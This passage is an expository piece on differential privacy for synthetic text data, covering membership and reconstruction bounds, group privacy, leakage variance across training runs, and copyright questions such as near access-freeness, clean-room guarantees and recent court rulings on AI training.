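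Suppose an attacker has a test that takes the synthetic corpus and answers "in" or "out" for Bob's email. Let $S$ be the set of all synthetic corpora for which the answer is "in". The test's true-positive rate (TPR) is the chance of "in" when the private corpus $D$ contains the email, which is $\Pr[M(D) \in S]$. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance of "in" when the clinic runs the same procedure on the corpus $D'$ without the email, which is $\Pr[M(D') \in S]$. The DP inequality holds for every set of outputs, so it holds for this one:

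$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

If a test has a false-positive rate of 1% and δ is tiny enough to ignore, its true-positive rate is at most about 2.7% at ε = 1 and about 20% at ε = 3. At ε = 8 the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 100%.

Suppose the attacker tests 10,000 townspeople, 100 of whom are patients with one email each in the corpus. The test wrongly flags about 99 of the other 9,900. On average, it correctly flags fewer than three patients at ε = 1 and about 20 at ε = 3, so most of the people it flags were never patients.

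The definition also holds with the two corpora swapped, and applying it that way to the answer "out" gives a second limit, $\text{TPR} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \delta - \text{FPR})$. At ε = 8 this limit is 99.97%, so it is no more useful than the first.

### Tighter limits

These limits are loose because a single pair of ε and δ does not fully describe a procedure. Some possible procedures with ε = 8 allow a nearly perfect attack, but developers mostly use procedures that add Gaussian noise, for which the exact limit is much lower. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, recommend describing such procedures by a number μ. For a single noisy count, μ is the largest change one record can make to the count, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If one record can change a topic count by at most 1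 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, μ is 0.1.

The attacker sees a noisy number and has to decide whether Bob's email raised it. To keep false positives at 1%, they must answer "in" only when the number is at least 2.33 standard deviations above what they would expect without the email. The email shifts the expected number by μ standard deviations. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the limit is

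$$\text{TPR} \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \mu\right)$$

For Gaussian noise, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ ≈ 1.67. The threshold is then 0.66 standard deviations above the shifted average, so the test catches Bob about 25% of the time. DP-SGD adds noise thousands of times to random batches, so its exact curve differs slightly from this one, but Gomez and colleagues found the fit nearly perfect. For one image classifier trained with DP-SGD, the most powerful test with a 10% false-positive rate has a true-positive rate of at most 61%. Someone who knew only ε and δ would have to assume that the true-positive rate could be as high as 99.95%.

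Bob may care less about membership than about what an attacker can learn from his email. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) covers three such attacks with one formula. In attribute inference, the attacker guesses one fact, such as a diagnosis. In reconstruction, they guess the whole record or something close to it. In re-identification, they produce a description that fits the unknown record and no other in the data, such as a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March.

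Kulynych and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every record except one and has some idea of what that one might contain. The attacker's baseline is their best chance of success without seeing the release. For each possible record $z$, let $S_z$ be the set of outputs that would lead the attacker to guess $z$ correctly. By the DP inequality, including $z$ in the corpus raises the probability of $S_z$ to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its value without $z$, plus δ. Now average over the possible records. Without $z$ in the corpus, the output has no connection to $z$, so the attacker's guess is right no more often than the baseline. It follows that

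$$\text{success} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{baseline} + \delta$$

This is the membership inequality with the baseline in place of the false-positive rate. Kulynych and colleagues proved that the same substitution works in the tighter curve. For Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives the following limits on the attacker's chance of success:

| Baseline | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
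| 0.01% (a rare disease) | 0.03% | 0.13% | 2% |
| 1% | 2% | 5.4% | 25% |
| 50% (an even yes-or-no question) | 61% | 76% | 95% |

At ε = 8, differential privacy guarantees little protection for a fact that an attacker could already guess half the time, but it limits the attacker's chance of recovering a random nine-digit number in a single record to less than one in 100,000.

The choice of formula also matters for real releases. The state-level data of the 2020 US census have ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A standard conversion from ε gives an upper limit of more than 99 percentage points on an attacker's gain over the baseline. An older, more careful method gives a limit of 73 points, and the method of Kulynych and colleagues gives 52. All three limits apply to the same release, so the lowest is the most informative.

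Assuming too low a baseline can also make a release look safer than it is. Someone who assumes the attacker knows little about Bob will report a small risk, but a neighbour who knows his age and saw him on crutches starts from a much higher baseline. Kulynych and colleagues therefore suggest using the largest gain over all baselines for high-risk releases. In the Gaussian example, the largest gain is about 11 points at ε = 1 and 60 at ε = 8.

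### Secrets that appear in several records

The limits so far apply to one record. Suppose Bob mentions his operation in ten emails, each protected at ε = 1. To find out how much protection the operation itself has, remove the ten emails one at a time. Let $P_0$ be the probability of some outcome with all ten in the corpus, $P_1$ with nine, and so on down to $P_{10}$ with none. Each removal allows a factor of $e$ and an extra δ, so $P_0 \le eP_1 + \delta$, and $P_1 \le eP_2 + \delta$. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives $P_0 \le e^2P_2 + e\delta + \delta$. After ten steps,

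$$P_0 \le e^{10} P_{10} + \delta\,(1 + e + e^2 + \dots + e^9)$$

The operation has only an ε = 10 guarantee, and δ has grown as well. For $k$ records, this rule, called group privacy, turns an (ε, δ) guarantee into one with these parameters, as given in *Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (2022):

$$\left(k\varepsilon,\; \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta\right)$$

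With ten records at ε = 1, δ grows by a factor of about 12,800. A δ of 10⁻⁵, which looked negligible, becomes 0.13.

The tighter curve makes this less severe but doesn't change the conclusion. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves a group rule that multiplies μ by the number of records. Ten emails raise μ from 0.27 to 2.7, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate can detect them 64% of the time, compared with 2% for a single email. The calculation assumes that all ten emails push the output in the same direction, which is roughly what ten mentions of the same secret do.

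Deduplication therefore strengthens DP. If the ten emails are copies of one message and the clinic deletes nine, the guarantee returns to ε = 1. Near-duplicates need more care, because whether one email is kept can depend on another. If a program deletes every email that closely resembles an earlier one, adding a single email could remove three others from the training data. The guarantee for the whole process would then be weaker than the guarantee for training alone.

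Deduplication also misses ten differently worded emails about the same operation, but grouping by user accounts for them. The simplest way to group by user is to cap the number of emails per person and apply the group formula in reverse. To guarantee ε = 1 per person with at most ten emails each, the clinic can run an ordinary email-level method at ε = 0.1, with a δ about 16 times smaller than the one it wants per person.

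This wastes some accuracy. Ponomareva and colleagues describe better options for DP-SGD, including one that draws whole users into each batch and clips each user's combined gradient. They also warn against keeping only one record per person by default, because extra records can make the corpus more varied and people who write a lot may write the most useful ones. A common suggestion is to cap each user's records at the median number per user.

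### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee does not cover some things that people would call a loss of privacy. Suppose the synthetic emails show that patients on a certain drug often report memory problems, and an employer who knows that Bob takes the drug now thinks less of his memory. DP does not prevent this, because the employer would have learned the same thing if Bob had never written to the clinic. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study that finds that smoking causes cancer and so affects what an insurer thinks of every smoker. They answer that such findings are the purpose of analysing data. This seems right as far as it goes, since a method that hid everything true of patients in general would produce a useless corpus. But the harm to Bob can be real, and preventing it is a matter for rules on how people use the findings.

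A user-level guarantee weakens when several people's data contain the same secret. If five relatives write about one person's illness, a guarantee of ε = 1 becomes ε = 5 for that illness. If a hundred employees have the same password in their mail, the guarantee gives it practically no protection. The clinic could protect whole families or companies as single units, but few corpora include enough families or companies for fine-tuning with DP. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend scrubbing identifiers as well, preferably by replacing real names and addresses with invented ones so that the text still reads naturally. Scrubbing works for passwords and phone numbers, which have a recognisable form, but much less well for a family's account of an illness.

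A badly chosen privacy unit causes a similar problem. For text from the open internet, nobody can list all the documents that mention a given person, so developers often protect single documents instead. Kulynych and colleagues note that their limits on risk then apply to a document rather than a person. The unit can also change by accident. Language-model trainers often save computing time by packing several short texts into one training example, and some programs split a text in two to fill the space. The developer then has to adjust the noise or the calculation. Ponomareva and colleagues advise leaving packing off with standard DP software. Where grouping by person is impossible, they ask developers to disclose the compromise when they publish the data. Some methods allow two guarantees at once, such as a strong one for each email and a weaker one for each person.

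### Personal data in public pretraining

The generator and the downstream model are both usually pretrained on the public web. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue that developers should not call the result private merely because they used differential privacy when training on the sensitive corpus.

In one thought experiment, a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chat messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the model as privacy-preserving. A man called Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly, adding his fax number and addresses. The company replies that his number came from the public training data, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 had memorised his details from technical documents he once sent to the government.

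Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can cause harm by revealing personal details even when the details were already online, because it can spread them far beyond their original setting. They compare this to doxxing, where someone gathers scattered personal details and posts them in one place. People also do not always choose to publish their details. GPT-2's training data included a log of a chat about sensitive political topics, whose participants probably did not know that anyone had recorded them.

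Tramèr and colleagues doubt that it will be enough for developers to explain the guarantee better, since people already find DP difficult when there is only one kind of data. They fear that leaks of supposedly public data will also damage trust in uses of DP that cover everyone, such as a census.

They suggest pretraining on curated sources such as Wikipedia, or on data whose owners have agreed to this use. Dropping public data altogether would greatly reduce accuracy, at least judging by results on images. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, the best model they cite that was trained from scratch with DP reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8. A model pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

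With synthetic data, the clinic can also search the emails for real phone numbers and addresses and delete them before training. This removes some of what the generator memorized from the web, but not what the downstream model has itself memorized. Tramèr and colleagues are right about the label, but their objection does not weaken the theorem. The clinic should promise patients only what the theorem guarantees, which is that their emails have a limited effect on the model.

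The largest pretrained models run only on remote servers, so people who use them have to send their private text to someone else. A synthetic corpus helps if a clinic uses it to train a model small enough to run on people's own devices.

### Why models with the same ε leak different amounts

Two generators trained with the same ε on the same corpus can differ greatly in what they reveal. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on about 33,000 emails from the energy company Enron, and Llama 2 models on profiles of invented authors. They varied the batch size, number of training steps and learning rate, adjusting the noise each time to keep ε and δ the same. They kept only models with at least 90% of the best improvement in predicting new text, then tested how well each had memorized particular secrets.

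For one set of profiles at ε = 8, some Llama models gave the correct genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others did so for very few. This does not contradict the guarantee, which is weak at ε = 8. The researchers had also enlarged this set fourfold by paraphrasing, so the same facts appeared in several records, and group privacy gives such facts weaker protection. But the number of records was the same for all these models, so it cannot explain why they differed.

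Raising the learning rate, the number of training steps or the batch size increased memorisation. The learning rate had the largest effect and the batch size the smallest, so doubling the batch size and halving the number of steps reduced leakage. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because the standard advice for getting better models at a fixed ε is to raise all three.

Part of the explanation is that ε is an upper limit on privacy loss, and the actual loss is much further below that limit in some training runs than in others. The usual calculation of ε does not include the learning rate. A model trained with a learning rate of zero would never change and could leak nothing, yet its calculated ε would be the same. The calculation also assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step, when in practice they see only the final model or its output. Hu and colleagues suggest that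 the models may differ in their actual values of ε. They estimated these values with an existing attack, but the estimates had almost no correlation with memorisation (−0.13). Either the attack was too weak to measure the actual values, or memorisation depends on something else.

Models with the same ε at one δ may have different ε at others. In a simulation, runs of 150, 500 and 2,000 steps all had ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶, but their guarantees differed at every other δ. Reporting μ would reveal some of these differences, but not the effect of the learning rate.

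A regulator therefore cannot test one model at ε = 8, find it safe, and approve every model with ε of 8 or less. The problem is smaller for methods that release a single set of noisy counts, such as a topic histogram, because their ε and δ determine the noise, which determines the risk. Hu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models directly, so their figures may overstate what an attacker could get from a synthetic corpus alone.

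### Choosing ε

Ponomareva and colleagues advise developers to keep ε as low as they can, with users as the privacy unit. They consider the formal guarantee meaningless on its own when ε is above 10. They do not think an ε of 1 is currently practical for fine-tuning large language models on complex text. Many developers will therefore use an ε between 1 and 10, where the limits in the table above vary most.

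A developer can instead start from the risk they are willing to accept. If the clinic decides that no attacker may gain more than 15 percentage points over their baseline, the standard conversion would require an ε of about 0.3. With Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact curve allows about 1.5. Kulynych and colleagues used the same 15-point limit when fine-tuning GPT-2 to classify film reviews. Their method of calculating the risk allowed less noise than an older one and raised accuracy from 52% to 70%. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) has since applied this approach to synthetic tables.

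Some text pipelines first generate a synthetic table of attributes and then fine-tune a model to write matching text. A tighter privacy calculation for these pipelines lowered the noise multiplier for fine-tuning from 2.34 to 2.18 at ε = 1, with no loss of protection.

Developers should state δ along with ε, because the same ε gives a different privacy guarantee at different values of δ. Gomez and colleagues give an example in which ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private in every respect than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The calculation of ε also has to match the training program. Many programs shuffle the data and work through it in fixed batches, but their developers calculate ε as if each record had entered each batch independently at random. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the true ε can then be up to four times the reported one.

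## What the mathematics and the courts say about copyrighted works

A novelist usually wants people to learn about her book, unlike a patient who wants nobody to learn about his operation. She usually objects only if a model reproduces the book or a developer copied it without permission. Differential privacy can help prevent the reproduction, but it does very little about the unauthorized copying.

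Under US law, a copyright holder who sues for copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to it. Two poets who independently write the same poem do not infringe each other's rights. Copyright covers an author's expression, but anyone may use the ideas, facts and methods in a work. Fair use also permits some copying of expression, as in parody or research. Judges decide fair use case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original.

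### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned access and similarity into a mathematical condition called near access-freeness (NAF). For every copyrighted work $c$, they compare the actual model $p$ with a "safe" model trained without access to $c$. In the strictest version, the model is $k$-NAF if, for every work $c$, prompt $x$ and output $y$,

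$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \text{safe}_c(y \mid x)$$

Summing over all outputs that resemble $c$ gives the same limit on the chance of copying it. A model with no access to a particular poem might write it by accident with probability $2^{-1000}$. If $k$ is 20, the actual model's probability is at most $2^{-980}$.

The condition looks like DP with $k$ in place of ε, but it restricts only what the model outputs. A model whose weights contained the whole training set would badly violate DP, yet it could satisfy NAF if it never output the text. Vyas and colleagues think this suits copyright because a few bits of a novel are too little to infringe, whereas a single bit can reveal whether someone has a disease.

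NAF also requires no added noise. The developer splits the corpus in two, so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and trains an ordinary model on each half. A combined model then gives every possible output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1. If one model has memorised a poem and gives it a probability of 90%, but the other gives it $2^{-1000}$, the combined model uses the lower figure and almost never outputs the poem. It can still produce text that is likely under both models.

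How well this works depends on how closely the two models agree. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between their predictions for a given prompt, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Then $k$ for that prompt is at most $-\log_2(1-d)$. A distance of one half gives a bound of 1, which is a strong guarantee. The bound grows without limit as $d$ approaches 1.

### How a near access-free model can copy word for word

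Cohen (2026) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can satisfy NAF and still reproduce its training data exactly. One of the proofs, based on an observation by Thomas Steinke, uses the splitting method itself.

Suppose the training program gives each model a lookup table. If a prompt describes the ideas of a work in the table, the model prints that work. Otherwise it answers normally. A children's book is in the first half of the corpus, and a user describes its theme without quoting it. The first model prints the book with probability 1 and gives every other output probability 0. The second model has no entry for the book and would print it only by chance, with probability, say, $2^{-1000}$. The combined model takes the lower of the two probabilities for each output, which is $2^{-1000}$ for the book and 0 for everything else, then rescales them to add up to 1. The book's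 probability becomes 1.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because $k$ can differ from prompt to prompt. Here $k$ is about 1,000, so the limit on the probability is $2^{1000}$ times $2^{-1000}$, or 1, which rules out nothing. A user who asked only for a book on a certain theme still receives somebody else's book.

Keeping $k$ small for every prompt does not solve the problem either, because people can send many prompts. Suppose the safe model ignores its prompt and flips a fair coin, so it copies nobody. Cohen constructs a model that treats the corpus as a string of bits and, when asked for a particular bit, flips a coin slightly biased towards the right answer. At $k = 0.1$, the coin is right about 53.6% of the time. Someone who asks for the same bit a thousand times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time. By asking more often, they can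 recover the whole corpus with high confidence. DP rules this out because its guarantee holds under post-processing, and so covers any number of prompts.

Nobody would build these models on purpose, and Cohen accepts that NAF may give useful protection in ordinary settings. But he discusses some evidence of weakness in practice, from an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator protected by a version of the method. When they gave the generator the original caption of a training image, it produced an infringing picture 0.4% of the time. Repeating the prompt and keeping the closest match raised this to 13.6%. Prompts optimised for the attack raised the rates to 8.5% for a single attempt and 77% for repeated attempts. The researchers had altered the method in a way that the original proof does not cover, so the results are a warning about the approach but do not refute the theorem.

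The legal argument for NAF has a separate problem. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, point out that someone who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied the same thing from elsewhere. Cohen agrees, and thinks NAF helps only to the extent that it makes similar outputs rare.

### Clean rooms and golden datasets

Cohen's own definition draws on clean-room design, a lawful way to make a compatible product. Engineers receive a specification of a rival's product but never see the product itself, so what they build counts as independent creation even if it resembles the rival's.

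A user writing a children's book with a model's help might produce something substantially similar to a copyrighted work $c$ even if the developer had removed every document derived from $c$ before training. This could happen by bad luck or because the user had read $c$ elsewhere. The user might also write something too similar to a work that was never in the corpus. Cohen calls the user β-blameless if the chance of either outcome with such a model is at most β, whichever work the developer had removed and whatever else the user knows.

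A training procedure is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies any copyrighted work with probability at most κ when using the actual model. Both definitions allow any number of prompts and any amount of editing, which closes the gap shown by the biased coin example. Someone who pastes in a copyrighted story and asks the model to repeat it is not blameless, so the definition does not cover them.

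The theorem also requires a golden dataset, in which at most one item derives from any one copyrighted work. Such a dataset could include the cover of the Beatles album *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It could include any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, because the painting is out of copyright. A licence for every item is not enough, because ten licensed adaptations of one novel would still repeat the novelist's expression ten times.

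Suppose a developer trains with (ε, δ)-DP on a golden dataset, counting each item as one record, and that items in the dataset derive from $N$ copyrighted works in total. Cohen proves that the training is (κ, β)-clean whenever

$$\kappa \ge (e^{\varepsilon}N + 1)\,\beta + N\delta$$

The proof divides copyrighted works into those with derivatives in the dataset and those without. For a work in the second group, there is nothing to remove, so the actual model and the imagined one are the same. Because the user is blameless, the chance of copying at least one work in this group is at most β.

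Because the dataset is golden, removing the derivatives of any one of the other $N$ works deletes exactly one item, so the datasets with and without that item are neighbours under DP. Whatever the user writes with the model is post-processing, so the DP inequality applies to the event that the user copies this work. That event has probability at most β with the imagined model, and therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon}\beta + \delta$ with the actual one. Summing this bound over the $N$ works and adding β for the first group gives $N(e^{\varepsilon}\beta + \delta) + \beta$, the formula above.

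The same argument covers a synthetic corpus written by a DP generator and any downstream model trained on it, since both are post-processing. It also holds however a court defines "substantially similar", because DP's limit on probability applies to every event, whether that is a word-for-word copy, a close paraphrase or a borrowed plot.

### What the bound requires in practice

Cohen gives an example with ε = 5 and 200,000 works. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying, while Stephen King, writing his next novel, might accept only one in a billion. Cohen's paper says these require β values of about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, but those figures do not match the formula, which multiplies β by 200,000 × $e^5$, or about 29.7 million. Before counting δ, the toast needs a β of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ and the novel about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Even at ε = 0, the strongest privacy guarantee, a β of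 10⁻⁶ would only limit the toast's risk to 20%, double the accepted level.

The other term, $N\delta$, is also hard to keep small. By the usual rule, a developer might choose a δ of 10⁻⁶ for a corpus of this size, which alone adds 20 percentage points to the upper bound on the risk. δ must be below 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the toast and below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the novel.

Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. This makes a great difference to the limit on the risk of copying, shown here without the contribution of δ:

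| | β = 10⁻⁶ | β = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 works, ε = 5 | No limit | 3% |
| 200,000 works, ε = 1 | 54% | 0.05% |
| 20,000 works, ε = 5 | No limit | 0.3% |
| 20,000 works, ε = 1 | 5.4% | 0.005% |

The actual risk may be much lower than these limits. The proof adds up the risk over all $N$ works, including those the user's output could never resemble. A photorealistic bird, for example, will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. Cohen suggests counting only the works that share the user's ideas. If 200 of the 200,000 works shared ideas with a wedding toast, a β of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ would be enough at ε = 5. This approach would need extra assumptions about which ideas can lead to similar works, and Cohen leaves the details open.

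Nobody, including the user, can check a user's β. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can avoid copying what they have read, except that most writers seem to avoid it every day. The theorem is therefore more useful for dividing responsibility than for measuring risk. Cohen proposes that the model's provider should pay for infringement if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could determine whether it does by examining the data, without reconstructing what the user was thinking.

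A golden dataset is much harder to make than a deduplicated one, because someone has to judge whether two quite different texts borrow from the same source, which may not be in the corpus. Cohen considers this feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, and hopeless for pretraining a large model. A developer could also commission new works, or buy data from a supplier who accepts liability for mistakes. If only part of the dataset is golden, the guarantee still holds for each work that meets the condition.

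### Rare facts and repeated expression

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that differential privacy (DP) and near access-freeness (NAF) are too strict in some respects and too lenient in others to serve as tests for copyright infringement.

They are too strict because they restrict everything a model learns from a document, including material that copyright law lets anyone use. Suppose only one article in a corpus of medical journals reports that a drug causes a rare reaction. Anyone may repeat that fact in their own words, but DP limits the article's influence on whether a model reports it, just as it would for a sentence of protected prose. Elkin-Koren and colleagues cite several lawsuits in which courts allowed heavy borrowing. CBS could use a writer's evidence and theories about the death of the gangster John Dillinger, because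 the court treated them as facts. Universal could film a story about a Jewish and an Irish father whose children marry, although a playwright had used that plot first.

DP is lenient about copying when the same expression appears in many training records. Andy Warhol made 16 works from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the singer Prince. If a training corpus contained all 16 but not the photograph, a model that reproduced Goldsmith's composition could still infringe her copyright. If the developer protects each picture at ε = 1, group privacy guarantees only ε = 16 for the composition they share. The guarantee weakens in the same way for a song whose lyrics are on hundreds of websites. DP is therefore weakest for the famous works that people are most likely to quote, adapt and sue over.

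Elkin-Koren and colleagues show why it is difficult to make NAF less strict by choosing safe models that were trained on a work and can borrow from it lawfully, for instance by writing parodies. A parody of one novel may be likely under the safe model for that novel, but it will be very unlikely under the safe model for another book if that model was never trained on the novel. Because the final model has to stay close to every safe model at once, it must also make the parody unlikely, even though the parody takes nothing from the other book.

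Cohen accepts most of this but denies that anyone wants to replace copyright law with a formula. The aim is to find conditions sufficient to prevent copying. A condition that is too strict can be improved, but one that is too lenient fails, so Cohen deals with repetition by requiring golden data.

That is a fair answer to the charge of leniency, but it requires someone to trace every quotation and cover version, which is a great deal of work. It answers the charge of strictness less well. People make synthetic data to keep the knowledge in a corpus, and facts that appear in only one document may be what makes the corpus valuable. If copyright is the only concern, a developer would do better with a method that removes protected expression and keeps the facts, but no such method comes with a proof.

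### The copies needed to build the generator

Everything so far concerns a model's output. Vyas and colleagues explicitly set aside whether the developer was allowed to copy the works. A developer who wants a DP substitute for a collection of novels has to copy and store the novels before applying any of the DP methods. Adding noise does not undo those copies, so their legality depends on a licence or an exception such as fair use.

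According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, the US Copyright Office concluded in a May 2025 report that some training uses may qualify as fair use and others may not. The Office also treated effective safeguards against infringing outputs as a point in the developer's favour. A DP guarantee could plausibly count as such a safeguard, but it would be only one of several considerations.

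Two federal judges in California ruled on the training of language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. The plaintiffs did not claim that Anthropic's model had given users infringing text, so the pirated library was unlawful regardless of what the model produced. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and the settlement received approval in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). A developer who trained a DP generator on the same pirated files could face the same claim.

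In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He also wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing books. This theory, called market dilution, would be a serious problem for anyone relying on DP, because the competing books need not resemble the originals and DP does not reduce their number. Alsup had rejected a similar argument two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write leads to more competing works.

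### Training on text derived from protected works

In the case closest to synthetic data, ROSS Intelligence wanted to build an AI search engine to compete with Westlaw, the legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion. ROSS trained on about 25,000 memos it had bought, rather than on the headnotes directly. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The memo writers used thousands of headnotes to frame their questions. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, they were instructed not to simply copy and paste.

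Many of the questions stayed very close to the originals anyway. The district court found that no reasonable juror could deny that the memo writers had copied 2,243 headnotes. The finished tool never displayed a headnote and showed users only passages from public court opinions. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case-tracking page, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, one issue on appeal is whether fair use protects training data for a tool with "only non-infringing outputs".

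On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that ROSS's use of Thomson Reuters' headnotes to train its AI was not fair use. In her opinion for the court, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and emphasised that ROSS had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with their owner. It was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

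*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the court's reasoning factor by factor. ROSS argued that it had used the headnotes only at an intermediate stage that its customers never saw. The court thought this made little difference, because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. ROSS could have written its questions from some ten million free court opinions, and the judges did not accept convenience as an excuse for using the headnotes instead.

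A synthetic corpus is also an intermediate stage that customers never see. The comparison fits one-to-one rewriting best, because each memo question depended closely on a single headnote, and DP at a small ε would not allow that dependence. But a DP generator still has to learn from the originals. If a company trained one on a competitor's manuals to replace them, a court could apply the same reasoning to the copies the company made in the process, however little of any one manual survived in the synthetic text.

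Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The court stressed that ROSS's tool was not generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in other AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), writing for the rights holders' group Copyright Alliance, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should concern the makers of generative models. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways.

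Mills reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. That seems too broad, because both the opinion's summary of its holding and Brinsa's account rest on the fact that ROSS was building a direct substitute for Westlaw. Williams (2026) wrote on 5 November in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that US courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

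### Memorised lyrics and detailed summaries

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 on the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction under German law, even though the weights are only numbers. It also held that the exception for text and data mining did not cover this reproduction. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that an image model was not an infringing copy of its training pictures because it did not store them.

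If other courts follow the one in Munich, DP will have a clear advantage over NAF. A NAF model can store a whole songbook in its weights as long as it never outputs the songs, while DP limits what the weights can retain from any one document. But popular lyrics appear on many pages, so the developer would first have to remove the duplicates, including quotations and altered versions.

US courts are also hearing claims about AI outputs that copy no sentence exactly. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein allowed a group of authors to continue their case against OpenAI, finding that a jury could consider ChatGPT's detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel. The following month, in *Advance Local v. Cohere*, Judge Colleen McMahon let news publishers pursue claims about AI-written summaries of their articles. Copyright doesn't protect the facts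 in news articles, but the publishers had plausibly alleged that the summaries also took the articles' expression. Neither judge decided whether the summaries infringed copyright.

A developer therefore cannot show that a synthetic corpus is safe just by searching it for long word-for-word matches. A list of noisy topic counts carries little risk because it contains almost no expression, while a corpus of detailed plot summaries, each written from one novel, carries much more. Cohen's theorem would cover borrowed plots as well as borrowed sentences. But the plot of a famous novel also appears in reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction, and a corpus that includes several of these is not golden.

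### Books memorised in pretraining

A pretrained model may already have memorised whole books, as Llama 3.1 70B did with a Harry Potter novel. Developers often train their models not to recite such text, but later fine-tuning can weaken this training and make the model reproduce long passages, even from books that are not in the fine-tuning data. Replacing the fine-tuning data with DP synthetic text does not remove the memorised books.

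Cohen's theorem also does not help if it covers only the private corpus. Suppose a pretrained model has memorized a novel that is not in the private corpus. Removing the novel from that corpus changes nothing, so the imagined clean room still includes a model that can recite it. A user who innocently asks for a story on the same theme could receive the novel even in the clean room. Under the definition, that user is not blameless, so the guarantee does not apply.

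Cohen suggests that fine-tuning a pretrained model is a promising use of the theorem because it needs only a modest golden dataset. This protects the books used in pretraining only if the pretrained model has not memorised them. A developer who needs to protect those books too would have to start from a model trained on licensed or out-of-copyright text, or compare the outputs with the books before anyone publishes the outputs.

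## Experiments on how much useful knowledge survives

A clinic could use synthetic emails to train a program that sorts messages by department, which only needs examples of what each department's messages are like. It could also use them to train a model that answers questions about a new drug, but that model has to learn facts that may appear only in the clinic's real emails. Most early experiments tested tasks like sorting, with encouraging results. A benchmark from June 2026 tested new facts, and DP synthetic text failed to pass on most of them.

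### Early results

In *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, Yue, Inan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained language model with DP and used it to generate synthetic text. On public benchmarks and private customer data, they found this text competitive with text generated the same way without DP.

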